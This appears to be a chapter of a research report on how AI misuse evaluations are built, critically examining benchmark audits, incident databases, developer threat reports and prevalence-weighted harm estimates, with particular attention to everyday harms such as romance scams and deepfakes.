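One large count of public benchmark questions points away from a bias towards catastrophic misuse over everyday misuse. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) sorted 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks by the model capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's code of practice. They found only 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, or about one in 11,500, and 31 on offensive cyber capabilities.

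There were too many questions to read by hand, so Prandi and colleagues used a language model as the judge. Experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions, and the researchers compared three models' labels with theirs. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found about three quarters of the capability labels the experts had assigned. Its agreement with the experts, corrected for chance, was 0.75, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then ran it on the whole collection.

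This is a sensible way to audit a very large suite, but it is least reliable on rare topics. If 17 is roughly the right number, the sample of 597 probably contained no questions on weapons, so good agreement on the sample is poor evidence that the judge can identify them. An auditor could search the suite for likely terms, such as the names of toxins, and have experts label the results separately. Still, the judge would have to have missed a great many weapons questions for them to make up a substantial part of this collection.

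The choice of benchmarks is a more serious difficulty. The six were:

- MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam, which test knowledge
- Big Bench Hard and CommonsenseQA, which test reasoning
- BBQ, which tests social bias
- TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods

None of them is a misuse benchmark. Prandi and colleagues chose them to find out whether the benchmarks that developers commonly cite could show compliance with European rules, and the choice is reasonable for that purpose. But MMLU draws on academic and professional exams, so it isn't surprising that it contains few weapons questions. The researchers also left out SecureBio, a test of biological risk, although their own review found that OpenAI and Anthropic used it. The count therefore shows that popular general benchmarks neglect catastrophic misuse, but it can't show that misuse benchmarks do.

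The same collection had little on everyday misuse either. The nearest category, a model's ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive people, contained 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total. Another 1,353 questions concerned a tendency to suggest or assist illegal acts. Both categories could include many kinds of question, so neither number is a count of fraud tests.

Prandi and colleagues calculated that 88% of the questions were relevant to "harmful manipulation", a risk that would include large-scale deception, by adding up the questions on five components. Of these, about 105,000 were on the tendency to state falsehoods as fact and 56,000 were on discriminatory bias, while only 642 were on manipulation itself. Some questions also belonged to more than one component, so the sum may count them twice. A company could cite the 88% as proof that manipulation is thoroughly tested, even though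 well under 1% of those questions deal with it directly. Auditors can prevent this by assigning each question to one main harm, as in the second step of the audit.

### What developers publish and what they use

Public benchmarks are only part of the testing. Reuel and colleagues compared 186 reports that developers issued at model release with 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders, about the same models. They scored each report from 0 to 3 for the detail it gave on seven subjects. A score of 0 meant it reported no evaluation, and 3 meant it gave enough detail for a reader to understand the test properly.

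Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. Part of this gap comes from how the study selected its sources. Reuel and colleagues scored every release report on all seven subjects, so a report that ignored a subject received a zero for it. They found the outside sources by searching for evaluations of those subjects, so a source that tested nothing relevant would normally have been left out. The averages support the conclusion that outsiders describe their tests more fully, but they don't show that outsiders test a typical model more thoroughly.

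The subject closest to everyday misuse is "sensitive content", which includes hate speech and targeted violence. Of the 186 release reports, 93 contained no evaluation of it. The average score was 2.0 for Google, about 1.3 for both OpenAI and Anthropic, and 0 for xAI. Outsiders gave this subject more attention than any other. Fraud, scams and impersonation were not among the seven subjects, so a developer could have tested for them extensively without raising its score.

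A low score may also mean that a developer ran a test but did not report it. Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that sensitive content "gets very intensive evaluation, especially at places like OpenAI and Anthropic", which the average score of 1.3 does not suggest. The same person said that companies often run evaluations only when these help to sell a product, affect other business results or satisfy a regulator. If that is right, fraud tests are most likely at companies whose customers or regulators ask for them.

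The study by Reuel and colleagues can't show whether developers pay more attention to catastrophic risks than to lower-level harms, because it measured only the latter. The researchers looked at joint evaluations with bodies such as the AI Security Institute, but excluded them because they dealt with subjects outside the study, such as biosecurity. A developer with 100 pages on pandemics and one on hate speech would have received the same score as a developer with only the page on hate speech.

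Outsiders also report most of the results on public safety benchmarks. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. For 98.2% of them, only one party, either the developer or an outsider, had reported a result. The developer was the only source for 0.8% of the pairs involving safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for benchmarks that test agents. An audit of public safety benchmarks therefore mostly covers what academics and other outsiders test.

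Prandi and colleagues reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and listed the 23 benchmarks that these companies used most. Nearly all test coding, mathematics, knowledge or reasoning. Only SecureBio concerns catastrophic misuse, and none concerns fraud or harassment. This fits the claim that developers put catastrophic misuse first, but one benchmark is very weak evidence. The list also leaves out tests that companies write for themselves, such as Anthropic's on surveillance and influence operations.

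Those private tests may matter more than any public suite. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and colleagues interviewed five people who had helped build safety benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry. Yet the interviewees said they did not use published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. Those in industry relied on red-teaming, records of how people used the product and user feedback. One had published a benchmark and presented it at a conference, but didn't know whether any developer had adopted it. Another thought companies often publicise such benchmarks for public relations.

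Five interviewees, recruited through the researchers' contacts and social media, can't represent an industry. Their work covered subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity, and none listed fraud or weapons as a focus. But the interviews give a plausible reason why public benchmarks and companies' own tests could have quite different gaps. A company that studies its user records may know a good deal about romance scams that no benchmark contains, or it may know nothing about them, and outsiders can't tell which.

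### Which version of the claim the counts support

These counts give little support to the narrow version of the claim, that developers' pre-release tests concentrate on catastrophic harms. Published benchmarks are a poor guide to what developers test in private, and the largest study of developers' release reports left out catastrophic harms. The better evidence is still in the companies' own frameworks and system cards, which attach consequences to results on weapons but not on fraud.

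Public benchmarks cover hate, sexual content and self-harm, and outsiders publish a great deal about the first two. The claim that misuse tests as a whole miss everyday misuse is therefore too strong if it means the subject is absent. The counts better support a more modest criticism of method, that most public safety benchmarks are badly suited to detecting split misuse because they send single messages from a fixed set and record a pass or a fail. Nothing in the counts suggests that this weakness is specific to small harms.

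Popular public benchmarks contain little about weapons, so a focus on catastrophic risks is also a poor explanation for their gaps. Prandi and colleagues argue that benchmarks favor bias and falsehoods because researchers have long worried about them and know how to write questions about them. That seems a likely reason for the neglect of fraud as well. A test can score a hateful sentence without context because it is offensive on its face, whereas a good scam message looks like an ordinary friendly one.

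None of these studies establishes how well existing test suites cover fraud, impersonation and sexual deepfakes. To find out, someone would have to look only at misuse benchmarks, code every item by type of harm, and count how many fraud items go beyond a single, openly criminal request in English.

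## Collecting evidence of the misuse that occurs

An audit can show that a test suite contains no requests for help with a romance scam, but not whether or how people use AI to run such scams. For that, evaluators turn to incident records, which are collections of reported real cases of harm or misuse. Volunteers and researchers compile some of them, mainly from news stories, and AI developers compile others from what they see on their own services. Some kinds of misuse are far more likely than others to be recorded, so these records may not show which kinds are most common.

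### How a case gets into a public record

Before the man with 400 correspondents can appear in a public record, a victim has to realise he deceived her and tell someone. A journalist has to hear of it and think it worth a story. Somebody has to know he used AI, which may be impossible if he used a chatbot only to write his messages. Whoever keeps the record has to find the story. If each of these four things happened half the time, independently of the others, one case in 16 would be recorded. For most small frauds the true proportion is probably much lower.

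Researchers rely mostly on three public records. The AI Incident Database takes news reports from contributors, and volunteer editors review them and group reports of the same event into one entry. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) counted 869 entries in the database as of January 2025, based on 4,406 reports. People also review the entries in the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository. The third record, the AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses software to select and label news stories automatically.

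An entry in an incident database may describe one crime or many. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for AI-driven romance scams against residents of Arizona. The software behind the OECD's incident monitor turned a general article about the growth of deepfakes into one incident, *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025). Counting entries would give that whole year of deepfakes the same weight as one forged video.

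Press attention is uneven too. The AI Incident Database lists 30 reports on a case in which fraudsters reportedly used a deepfake of a finance chief to take $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. It lists one report on a 79-year-old woman in Bengaluru who reportedly lost about $40,000 to an investment scam that used a fake video of a well-known businessman. An evaluator who counted reports would give the Arup fraud 30 times the weight of the Bengaluru scam. Counting each case once avoids this, but still misses cases that no journalist covered.

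Totals for a single year are also less reliable than they look. The news site TechRound reported that the AI Incident Database logged 346 cases in 2025, 179 of them involving deepfakes, but these figures come from the publication Cybernews, which sorted the entries itself. Daniel Atherton's posts on the database's blog suggest a higher total. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) reports almost a hundred new entries for February and March. Atherton's June post (2025) reports over eighty for April and May, and his November post (2025) covers 101 entry numbers from August to October. Atherton (2026) adds 108 from November to January. At that pace, the editors would have added more than 400 entries during 2025.

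The most likely explanation is that Cybernews counted only events dated 2025, while the editors also add older ones, such as a 2020 case in their winter batch. A rise in new entries can therefore mean that the editors worked through a backlog. Atherton does support the general pattern in the Cybernews figures, since he describes impersonation for profit, especially fake investment offers, as the largest theme in the winter batch.

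### What researchers found in the news

In *Generative AI Misuse*, Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024) at Google made an early attempt to sort news reports of misuse by method and motive. They collected 191 cases from reports published between January 2023 and March 2024, using a private tool that monitors social media, blogs and news sites, and their own keyword search. Two of them read each report independently. They recorded the offender's tactics and, where the report allowed a reasonable guess, goal. They excluded unintended harms.

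| Goal | Times counted | Share | Most common tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influencing public opinion | 66 | 26.5% | Impersonating a real person |
| Making money from products or services | 51 | 20.5% | Mass-producing content |
| Scams and fraud | 45 | 18.1% | Impersonating a real person |
| Research | 37 | 14.9% | Prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that an AI system reads) |
| Harassment | 16 | 6.4% | Making sexual images without consent |
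| Reaching a larger audience | 9 | 3.6% | Using someone's work without permission |
| Terrorism and extremism | 4 | 1.6% | Inventing online personas |
| Cyberattacks | 3 | 1.2% | Mass-producing content |

The remaining 18 counts fall under parody, child abuse, hate, other small categories and unclear motives. Across all goals, impersonation was the most common tactic, with 55 counts (22%). Mass-produced content had 34, invented personas 31 and faked evidence 29. Most cases required very little technical skill.

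The shares are based on counts of tactics, so a fraud that combined three tactics could count three times. Marchal and colleagues describe them as shares of reported cases, but the counts add up to 249, more than the 191 cases. The "research" row is mostly attacks that specialists made on AI systems to show that it could be done, which isn't misuse in the sense used here. Without that row, the share for scams and fraud rises from 18% to 21%.

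Sorting by goal also separates harms that an evaluator may want to see together. Marchal and colleagues counted 22 cases of people making sexual images of adults without their consent. They put 11 of these under making money, because the offenders sold the images or a paid "undressing" service, and only 8 under harassment. An evaluator who looked only under harassment would miss more than half of the cases.

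The cases in the study end in March 2024, and Marchal and colleagues expected new patterns of misuse as models gained abilities. The study's figures can show that impersonation was already a common complaint then, but they aren't a guide to proportions in 2026.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), a Carnegie Mellon University study, covers more cases and includes accidents as well as misuse. Its 499 incidents come from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and all involved generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Malicious use contributed to 198 of them (40%). Across all 499 incidents, impersonation or identity theft was a harm in 108 (22%), loss of money in 52 and sexualisation in 46.

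The coding rules probably made small harms look rarer than they were. Li and colleagues recorded only the two most severe harms per incident, and they judged severity partly by the size of the group affected. If a fake video of a politician misled voters, damaged his reputation and persuaded one viewer to hand over their savings, the viewer's loss would be the harm most likely to be left out of the data. Li and colleagues also assumed the worst case when a report didn't make clear whether any harm had occurred, so some recorded harms may never have happened.

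Malicious use was the most common cause in incidents involving images, audio or video, but for incidents involving text, Li and colleagues highlight another prevalent cause: models stating falsehoods as fact. One possible reason is that people can often recognise a forged video as the work of AI but can't tell whether AI wrote a fraudulent letter. If so, news records understate text-based misuse, which is the kind that tests of chatbots most need to cover.

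The newest and largest of these studies, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), coded 1,331 incidents in which a child suffered harm or plausibly could have. Sexualisation was the most common harm to the individual child, with 316 incidents (24%), and sexual exploitation accounted for another 131. In one case, in Almendralejo, Spain, in 2023, school students ran ordinary photographs of girls in their school through a nudify app and shared the results. Because the girls never used the app, tests of how an AI system treats its child users would miss the harm to them.

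Jiao and colleagues recorded one main cause for each incident, which was malicious use in 228 (17%). This figure is less reliable than those for harms. On a sample of 150 incidents, the coders' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.67 out of 1 for causes and 0.73 for harms. The researchers call their findings on causes provisional. Coders found it particularly hard to separate malicious use from improper use, a distinction that evaluators of misuse need.

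Another difficulty is that about 86% of these incidents came from the OECD's monitor, which the Carnegie Mellon team had refused to use because software selects its entries and the monitor defines an incident broadly. Jiao and colleagues reduced the problem by coding each incident by hand and excluding duplicates and speculative reports with no actual event, but the monitor's software still selected the stories they saw.

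### How the rules for inclusion shape the result

The rules for including a case can determine what a study appears to show about misuse. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database and other sources, and kept 68. It attributed 76% of these to flaws in the AI model, 15% to intentional abuse and 9% to technical faults. Someone who read only the percentages might conclude that deliberate misuse is a minor problem.

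However, the 68 cases had to meet three conditions. The system had to be a text chatbot or something similar, which excludes deepfakes. At least a significant part of the conversation had to be public, and fraudsters have no reason to publish theirs. The failure also had to be capable of harming the organisation that offered the chatbot, for example by embarrassing it, so a pensioner's lost savings would not be enough. These conditions make sense for Le Jeune and colleagues, who wanted to help companies that put chatbots in front of customers, but they make the collection almost useless for estimating how much fraud involves AI.

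Four of the studies can be set side by side, because all of them drew at least partly on the AI Incident Database:

| Study | Cases | What gets in | Share put down to deliberate misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 499 | Incidents involving generative AI | 40% |
| Rao and colleagues | 869 | Every entry in the database up to January 2025 | 22% |
| Jiao and colleagues | 1,331 | Incidents involving any kind of AI in which a child suffered or risked harm | 17% |
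| Le Jeune and colleagues | 68 | Public text conversations that could harm the chatbot's provider | 15% |

Misuse is more than twice as prominent in the first row as in the last, and much of the difference comes from the studies' rules for including incidents and recording their causes. Li and colleagues recorded every cause that contributed to an incident, whereas Jiao and colleagues allowed only one. Jiao and colleagues also included older kinds of AI, such as a school's weapons detector that mistook a bag of chips for a gun. The Google study isn't in the table because it included only cases of misuse.

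An evaluator collecting cases should therefore write the rule for including them before starting. For everyday misuse, the rule could be that a person used an AI system on purpose to harm someone, and that the source gives some evidence that AI played a part. For each case, the evaluator can then record the language, the number of requests, whether the offender hid his purpose, and the numbers of offenders and victims. The audit also records most of these features for test items, so the evaluator can compare the two sets of results line by line. For example, the comparison will clearly show a gap if most recorded romance scams run over several conversations and no test does.

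It also helps to record the evidence that AI was involved. A court document that includes the offender's chat history is strong evidence, while a victim's impression that the messages "sounded like a robot" is weak. A company selling fraud protection has a reason to attribute too much fraud to AI.

### What experts expect and what the news reports

Rao and colleagues compared the AI Incident Database with two collections of possible harms, one from developers and one from researchers, to find out whether experts worry about the harms that actually occur.

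The developers' collection came from Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share AI models. Rao and colleagues obtained 461,181 model cards from July 2024 and searched them for sections on risk. They used the language model GPT-4o to extract the risks, then merged duplicates by computer and by hand, leaving 2,863 distinct risks. The researchers' collection was the MIT Risk Repository, which contains 967 risks from 43 published frameworks.

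Malicious use made up 22% of the harms in the incident database, 17% of the risks named by researchers and 4% of those named by developers. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation accounted for 15 of the 22 percentage points, and disinformation, surveillance and large-scale influence for the other 7. Rao and colleagues conclude that researchers and developers both tend to overlook malicious use.

The gap for developers is large, but the cards are a poor record of what developers think. Only 64,116 of them (14%) had a risk section, and about 85% of those sections contained no real information, usually because nobody had filled in the standard template. The remaining 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of a risk. The 4% is a share of all these mentions, including copies, and 96% of the risk sections on Hugging Face were exact duplicates. A warning about bias on one popular model's card may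 recur on thousands of models derived from it.

Many of these developers also have little reason to mention fraud. For example, someone who shares a small program for sorting film reviews can reasonably leave out romance scams. Large AI companies also publish model cards on Hugging Face, but the 4% figure doesn't show what they in particular think, and it doesn't cover their private tests.

The gap for researchers is only five points, and the comparison has a more basic problem. A list of possible harms names fraud once or a few times, however many frauds there are. If a researcher wrote a perfect list of ten harms, fraud would make up 10% of the list even if it made up 90% of real cases, and the researcher would not have overlooked it.

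Labelling could also account for part of the five-point difference, because GPT-4o categorised the incidents while people categorised the researchers' risks. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on those risks, it matched the human labels 83% of the time, and when it disagreed, it most often chose malicious use. Rao and colleagues point out that many of these risks could reasonably go in either category. Labelling errors of this size might explain the difference between 17% and 22%, but they can't explain the difference between 4% and 22%.

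The comparison supports only the conclusion that people who share AI models rarely warn about deliberate misuse, while news reports of harm from AI often involve it. Because the comparison is based on warnings rather than tests, it can't show how well anyone's tests cover fraud.

Fraud and influence account for nearly all of the 22%, so weapons, including biological ones, and other catastrophic misuse can make up very little of it. But a record of past harms can't include a catastrophe that has never happened. Incident records can therefore give evaluators good reasons to add tests for everyday harms, but they can't justify removing tests for rare and severe ones.

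### What developers see

Developers can see something that journalists usually can't, namely what the offender asked the AI system to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas:

- cyber operations
- influence operations
- surveillance
- scams and fraud
- biological misuse
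- conventional weapons development
- distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers in order to copy its abilities

Harassment does not have an area of its own, and neither do sexual deepfakes, for which offenders would use an image or video generator.

Reports like this are most useful for their detail about how offenders work. In one case, Anthropic followed several people it suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. One of them, a French speaker, used ten rented cloud servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys that programmers had left in the code. He also ran an online shop for stolen payment-card records that included a map of the victims' addresses.

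Anthropic classes this case as a cyber operation, which fits the break-ins. But it could also lead to distributed harm, because each customer of the shop could commit small frauds against many cardholders. An evaluator who read only the section on scams would miss the case. The case also shows why a list of harms should allow for links between them, since a test of hacking skills would not measure how much AI helped with the shop.

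The same group shows why it is hard to count offenders by account. During their break-ins, the attackers stole keys that other organisations used to pay for AI services, then used one of them for about three weeks to attack more targets and work on the card shop. Anyone counting accounts might count an ordinary business customer and several criminals as one user.

Other cases, such as a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users, are closer to everyday misuse. OpenAI publishes similar reports, and one of its cases from 2026 was a dating scam aimed at men in Indonesia. Such cases confirm that offenders use general-purpose chatbots for romance fraud, including in languages other than English, but a handful of cases can't show how common this is.

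Anthropic says that it reports the most notable and novel activity it has found, and that these cases "aren't typical misuse". That is a sensible choice for a report meant to warn other companies about new methods, but it means that a man who uses a chatbot to write affectionate messages to 400 strangers is unlikely to appear, however many men do the same, because his method is no longer new.

News coverage and developers' reports can therefore give opposite impressions of how common hacking is. Cyberattacks account for 3 of the 249 counts in the Google study, yet Anthropic opens its report with a long section on them. Some of the difference is real, because models became much better at hacking between 2024 and 2026. The rest arises because journalists hear from people who have lost money or seen a fake video, while threat intelligence teams search for organised attackers and report the most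 striking cases. Neither group can tell what share of all misuse is hacking.

Anthropic also tries to estimate uplift by considering the speed, scale and depth of each operation. These measures would also suit fraud well, with scale measured by the number of victims. But the estimates are the company's own judgements about single cases, without a comparison group of offenders who had no AI.

A more serious problem for test design is that developers can report only the misuse they detect. If a fraudster spreads his requests over several accounts and none looks suspicious, he won't appear in their reports. An evaluator who builds tests entirely from developers' cases will tend to test for misuse that the safeguards already catch, so the system will look safer than it is. News reports and court documents are a useful check, because victims and police can uncover fraud that the developer missed.

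Developers also can't see requests to open-weight models that people download and run on their own computers. This matters especially for sexual deepfakes. Whenever Li and colleagues could identify the tool behind a nudified image, it was built on an open model such as Stable Diffusion. A threat report from a company that offers only a hosted chatbot will therefore contain little about this harm, even if the harm is widespread.

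### From recorded cases to real numbers

The number of recorded cases is roughly the number that occurred multiplied by the chance that any one of them gets recorded. Suppose a database contains 40 deepfake frauds against companies and 20 romance scams. If one company fraud in 10 reaches the database, about 400 occurred. If one romance scam in 10,000 does, about 200,000 occurred. Romance scams would then be 500 times as common as company frauds, even though the database contains half as many.

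These chances are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. But several things are likely to make them low for small, distributed harms:

- **Single events.** The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it should be sudden. Li and colleagues warn that harms which build up over time are unlikely to appear. The losses caused by a thousand scammers over a year have no date on which a journalist could report them.
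- **Silent victims.** People who have sent money to an imaginary lover may be too ashamed to tell anyone. Jiao and colleagues make a similar point about children, whose dependence on a chatbot can develop in private without ever producing an event to report.
- **Language.** The search terms that Marchal and colleagues list are English words and the names of AI models. Their monitoring tool may have found stories in other languages, but the manual search would have missed a scam reported only in Indonesian.
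- **Novelty.** Journalists like a new kind of crime more than the thousandth example of an old one, and so do threat intelligence teams. A common form of misuse could disappear from the records while it continues to grow.

The last of these makes trends particularly hard to interpret. If the number of recorded deepfake scams doubles, there may be twice as many scams, or people may have become better at spotting deepfakes. If the number falls, editors may have lost interest in the subject.

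To work out how often people misuse a chatbot, an evaluator needs the number of users or conversations as well as a count of incidents. News records don't contain that number, so even a complete count of incidents would not give a rate. Studies of chat logs can supply some of the missing information, but they have problems too.

Police and consumer agencies record fraud complaints whether or not newspapers cover them, but their statistics don't always show which frauds involved AI. For example, the AI Incident Database's entry on Arizona cites data from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which put reported losses from online romance scams in the state at over $47 million between 2022 and 2023. This figure covers all romance scams, so it is at most an upper limit on reported losses from those that involved AI. The entry also gives losses of $325 million for 2023 alone, so the two figures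 can't measure the same thing.

Crime statistics would be useful evidence of AI misuse only if they recorded AI involvement separately. Adding a question about AI to the complaint form would be easy, but victims are often poorly placed to answer it. A victim knows whether she received a strange video call, but not whether a chatbot wrote the messages. Investigators who have seized an offender's computer are better placed to know, but they see only the small share of frauds that end in a seizure.

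In the meantime, an evaluator can use incident records to decide which forms of misuse to test for, but not to get a percentage for use in calculations. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a form of misuse exists, and its details can go into a threat scenario, which is an account of who might misuse a system, how, against whom and with what result. If different kinds of record show the same misuse, that is stronger evidence that it is more than a curiosity. Fraud by impersonation appears in the Google study, the Carnegie Mellon study and the database editors' summaries, so a set of misuse tests that left it out would be hard to defend.

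Marchal and colleagues point to aviation as a model, where a shared system collects anonymised safety data, and Li and colleagues mention that the American research organisation MITRE is developing a confidential repository of AI incidents. Confidentiality would encourage companies to share cases they would rather not publish, but they could still send in only the striking ones. An evaluator would learn more about everyday misuse from a random sample of 200 accounts banned for fraud, including the ordinary and clumsy attempts, than from the 20 most sophisticated.

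## Weighing test results by how often a misuse occurs and how much harm it does

Incident records can help an evaluator decide what to test, but they don't show how to compare the results. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests for insulting jokes and 95% of requests for help with nerve agents. If users send a million joke requests and 100 nerve-agent requests a year, the model will write 50,000 jokes and help with nerve agents five times. The five nerve-agent answers are more worrying. A refusal rate doesn't account for how often people make a request or how much harm the answer does.

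### Adjusting a refusal rate for prevalence

Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by prevalence, which is how often a kind of request occurs in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The result estimates what share of all requests are harmful in a particular way and get an answer. Yu and colleagues calculated it for Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024. They took its refusal rates from the AIR 2024 benchmark and the prevalences from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of about a million logged exchanges with ChatGPT. The last column below gives each result as recalculated from the numbers in the same row.

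| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Result as printed | Result recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.00007 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0115 | 0.0015 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0012 | 0.0090 |

In the main table, the results for violence and sexual content don't match the other figures in their rows, and they put the two categories in the wrong order. The appendix gives Haiku's refusal rate as 0.806 for sexual content and 0.848 for violence, which produces results of 0.0115 for sexual content and 0.0012 for violence. The refusal rates and results appear to have been swapped between the two rows of the main table, while the prevalences were left in place. The main text repeats the mistake, so someone who skipped the appendix would think that violence was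 Haiku's most frequent failure.

Using the appendix's figures, about one in every 87 requests of any kind would be a sexual request that Haiku answers, and about one in 830 would be a violent request that it answers. Haiku's calibrated frequency for sexual content is roughly 1,000 times that for self-harm, because sexual requests are nearly 120 times as common and Haiku is about nine times as likely to answer them.

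Yu and colleagues say the adjustment preserves the ranking of models. This is true within a category, because the formula multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number, but it need not be true of totals. Claude 3 Opus refused a larger share of requests overall than Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta (84% against 71%), but a smaller share of the sexual requests (69% against 80%). The four calibrated frequencies add up to about 0.020 for Opus and 0.014 for Llama, so Llama has the better total despite its lower overall refusal rate. A developer that wanted to improve this total would work almost entirely on sexual content, whether or not those requests did much harm.

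Yu and colleagues also mention filling a benchmark with requests in proportion to their prevalence. Based on the four WildChat figures, a benchmark of 1,000 requests would contain about 858 on sexual content, 114 on violence, 20 on hate and only 7 on self-harm, which is too few for a reliable measurement. Their other suggestion, reporting the calibrated frequencies next to the refusal rates, seems better because each category can still be tested thoroughly.

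### What prevalence in chat logs represents

Yu and colleagues warn that WildChat is a biased sample, and they use it to illustrate a pattern, not to make precise estimates. The bias matters a good deal for sexual content. *WildChat* reports that at least one of two automatic classifiers flagged 10.46% of users' messages as toxic. One of them, OpenAI's moderation tool, classed 88.51% of the toxic user messages it found as sexual. The moderation tool also found more toxicity in WildChat than in five other collections of chat data, so the same model could get a much lower calibrated frequency with a different set of logs.

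The measured rate of toxicity also depends on the classifier. *ShareChat* (2025), which collects conversations from five services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, compares the same two classifiers, Detoxify and OpenAI's tool. Detoxify gave the higher toxicity rate for users' messages on four of the five services, while OpenAI's tool gave the higher rate for the chatbots' answers on four of the five. Detoxify supports only some languages, so the analysis included only about 72% of the ChatGPT messages and would have missed abuse in other languages.

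The two halves of the formula also come from different kinds of requests. A language model wrote most of the AIR 2024 prompts, with human review, and they ask for things that laws or company policies restrict. The WildChat prevalences come from flagged messages that real people sent, many of which may be harmless, such as a love scene in a novel. Multiplying the failure rate on restricted requests by the prevalence of flagged messages gives a meaningful number only if the two sets of requests are similar.

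Fraud is even harder to measure, because none of the four categories covers it and a toxicity classifier would probably miss the romance scammer's innocent-looking requests. Those requests would count as ordinary use, so the prevalence of fraud would look close to zero. The prevalence of a misuse in chat logs shows at most how often people in that sample openly asked for it, on that service and at that time.

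A developer can use its own logs to estimate how often a new model will misbehave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), researchers took real user conversations with an older model, had a newer model write the next answer, and counted how often it misbehaved. For example, they had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from GPT-5.2 and compared the results with GPT-5.4's record after release. In six of nine categories of disallowed content, this method estimated rates more accurately than tests with deliberately challenging prompts.

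The method avoids the mismatch in the formula because it measures prevalence and failures in the same conversations. But a person or program still has to recognise which answers are harmful. A developer that can't tell a romance scammer from a lonely man will undercount scams in real traffic, just as it does in WildChat.

### Adding severity

A calibrated frequency counts every answered request equally, so an evaluator also needs a measure of severity to estimate expected harm. Several recent methods include one, but they mostly measure the severity of an answer and leave out how often people make the request.

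*SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark for dangerous scientific requests, scores each answer with this formula:

score = hazard level × refusal indicator × (executability + new risk) ÷ 8

The hazard level of the request runs from 1 to 5. The refusal indicator is 0 if the model refused and 1 if it didn't. Executability is how usable the answer is, and new risk is how much it adds to what people could already find out. Both are rated from 1 to 4. A barely useful answer to a level 5 request scores 5 × 2 ÷ 8 = 1.25, while a fully useful answer to a level 2 request scores 2. It is reasonable for the first to score lower, since a vague answer about a terrible weapon may not help anyone.

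The highest possible score for an answer is only 20 times the lowest score above zero (5 against 0.25). A scale like this can rank answers within one field, but it can't compare a $5,000 fraud with an attack that kills a million people, because the attack does far more than 20 times as much harm.

*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, reports a figure called expected harm. A judge model gives each harmful answer up to 25 points each for completeness, ease of carrying it out, availability of the materials, and novelty. Refusals and empty answers count as zero. If a model answered 10% of the requests and those answers averaged 60 points, its expected harm would be 6. This is an average over the test requests, so it would stay at 6 whether people made such requests once a year or a million times a day.

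In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a model grades each unsafe answer as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on both the worst harm that could follow and the chance of real-world harm. An answer can be graded high either because the worst case is severe or because a moderate harm is very likely. The grade doesn't show which, and that distinction matters for comparing catastrophe with everyday misuse. Evaluators should record severity and likelihood separately and combine them only at the end.

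### A worked estimate in dollars

Yu and colleagues also show how a test score might be turned into money. They use a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation that multiplies several approximate factors to find the right order of magnitude. Its general form is:

expected harm = benchmark failure rate × prevalence × severity

Their example is how much a chatbot service with 1,000 daily users might have to pay each year because the chatbot violates copyright.

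| Factor | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per year | About 3 million | Assumes 10 requests per user per day |
| Share of requests that are jailbreaks aimed at copyrighted material | 1 in 100 | 9,845 of 1,039,785 WildChat requests matched well-known jailbreaks; nobody knows how many concerned copyright |
| Chance that such a request succeeds | 1 in 100 | GPT-4 Turbo's rate of about 0.6% on HarmBench |
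| Chance that a violation leads to a lawsuit or payment | 1 in 1,000 | 3,944 new US federal copyright cases a year, against about 2 million takedown notices |
| Loss per case | About $32,000 | A typical award among 202 US cases from 2011 to 2020 |

Multiplying the five factors gives about $10,000 a year. The rounding does little damage, since the unrounded inputs give about $13,000.

The number of requests is an assumption, but a real service could replace it with its own count. The share of requests aimed at copyrighted material is the biggest guess. Yu and colleagues had no figure for it, so they used the share of requests that are jailbreaks, as if every jailbreak were about copyright. If only one in 100 were, the estimate would fall to $100. They note that the estimate could also be too low, because users can ask for a paywalled article without a jailbreak.

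The chance of a lawsuit is also a guess. It is the ratio of court cases to takedown notices. A copyright owner who finds a pirated film online can send a notice, but will rarely see what a chatbot told one user in private. Only the success rate comes from testing a model, and it applies to one model and one set of jailbreaks.

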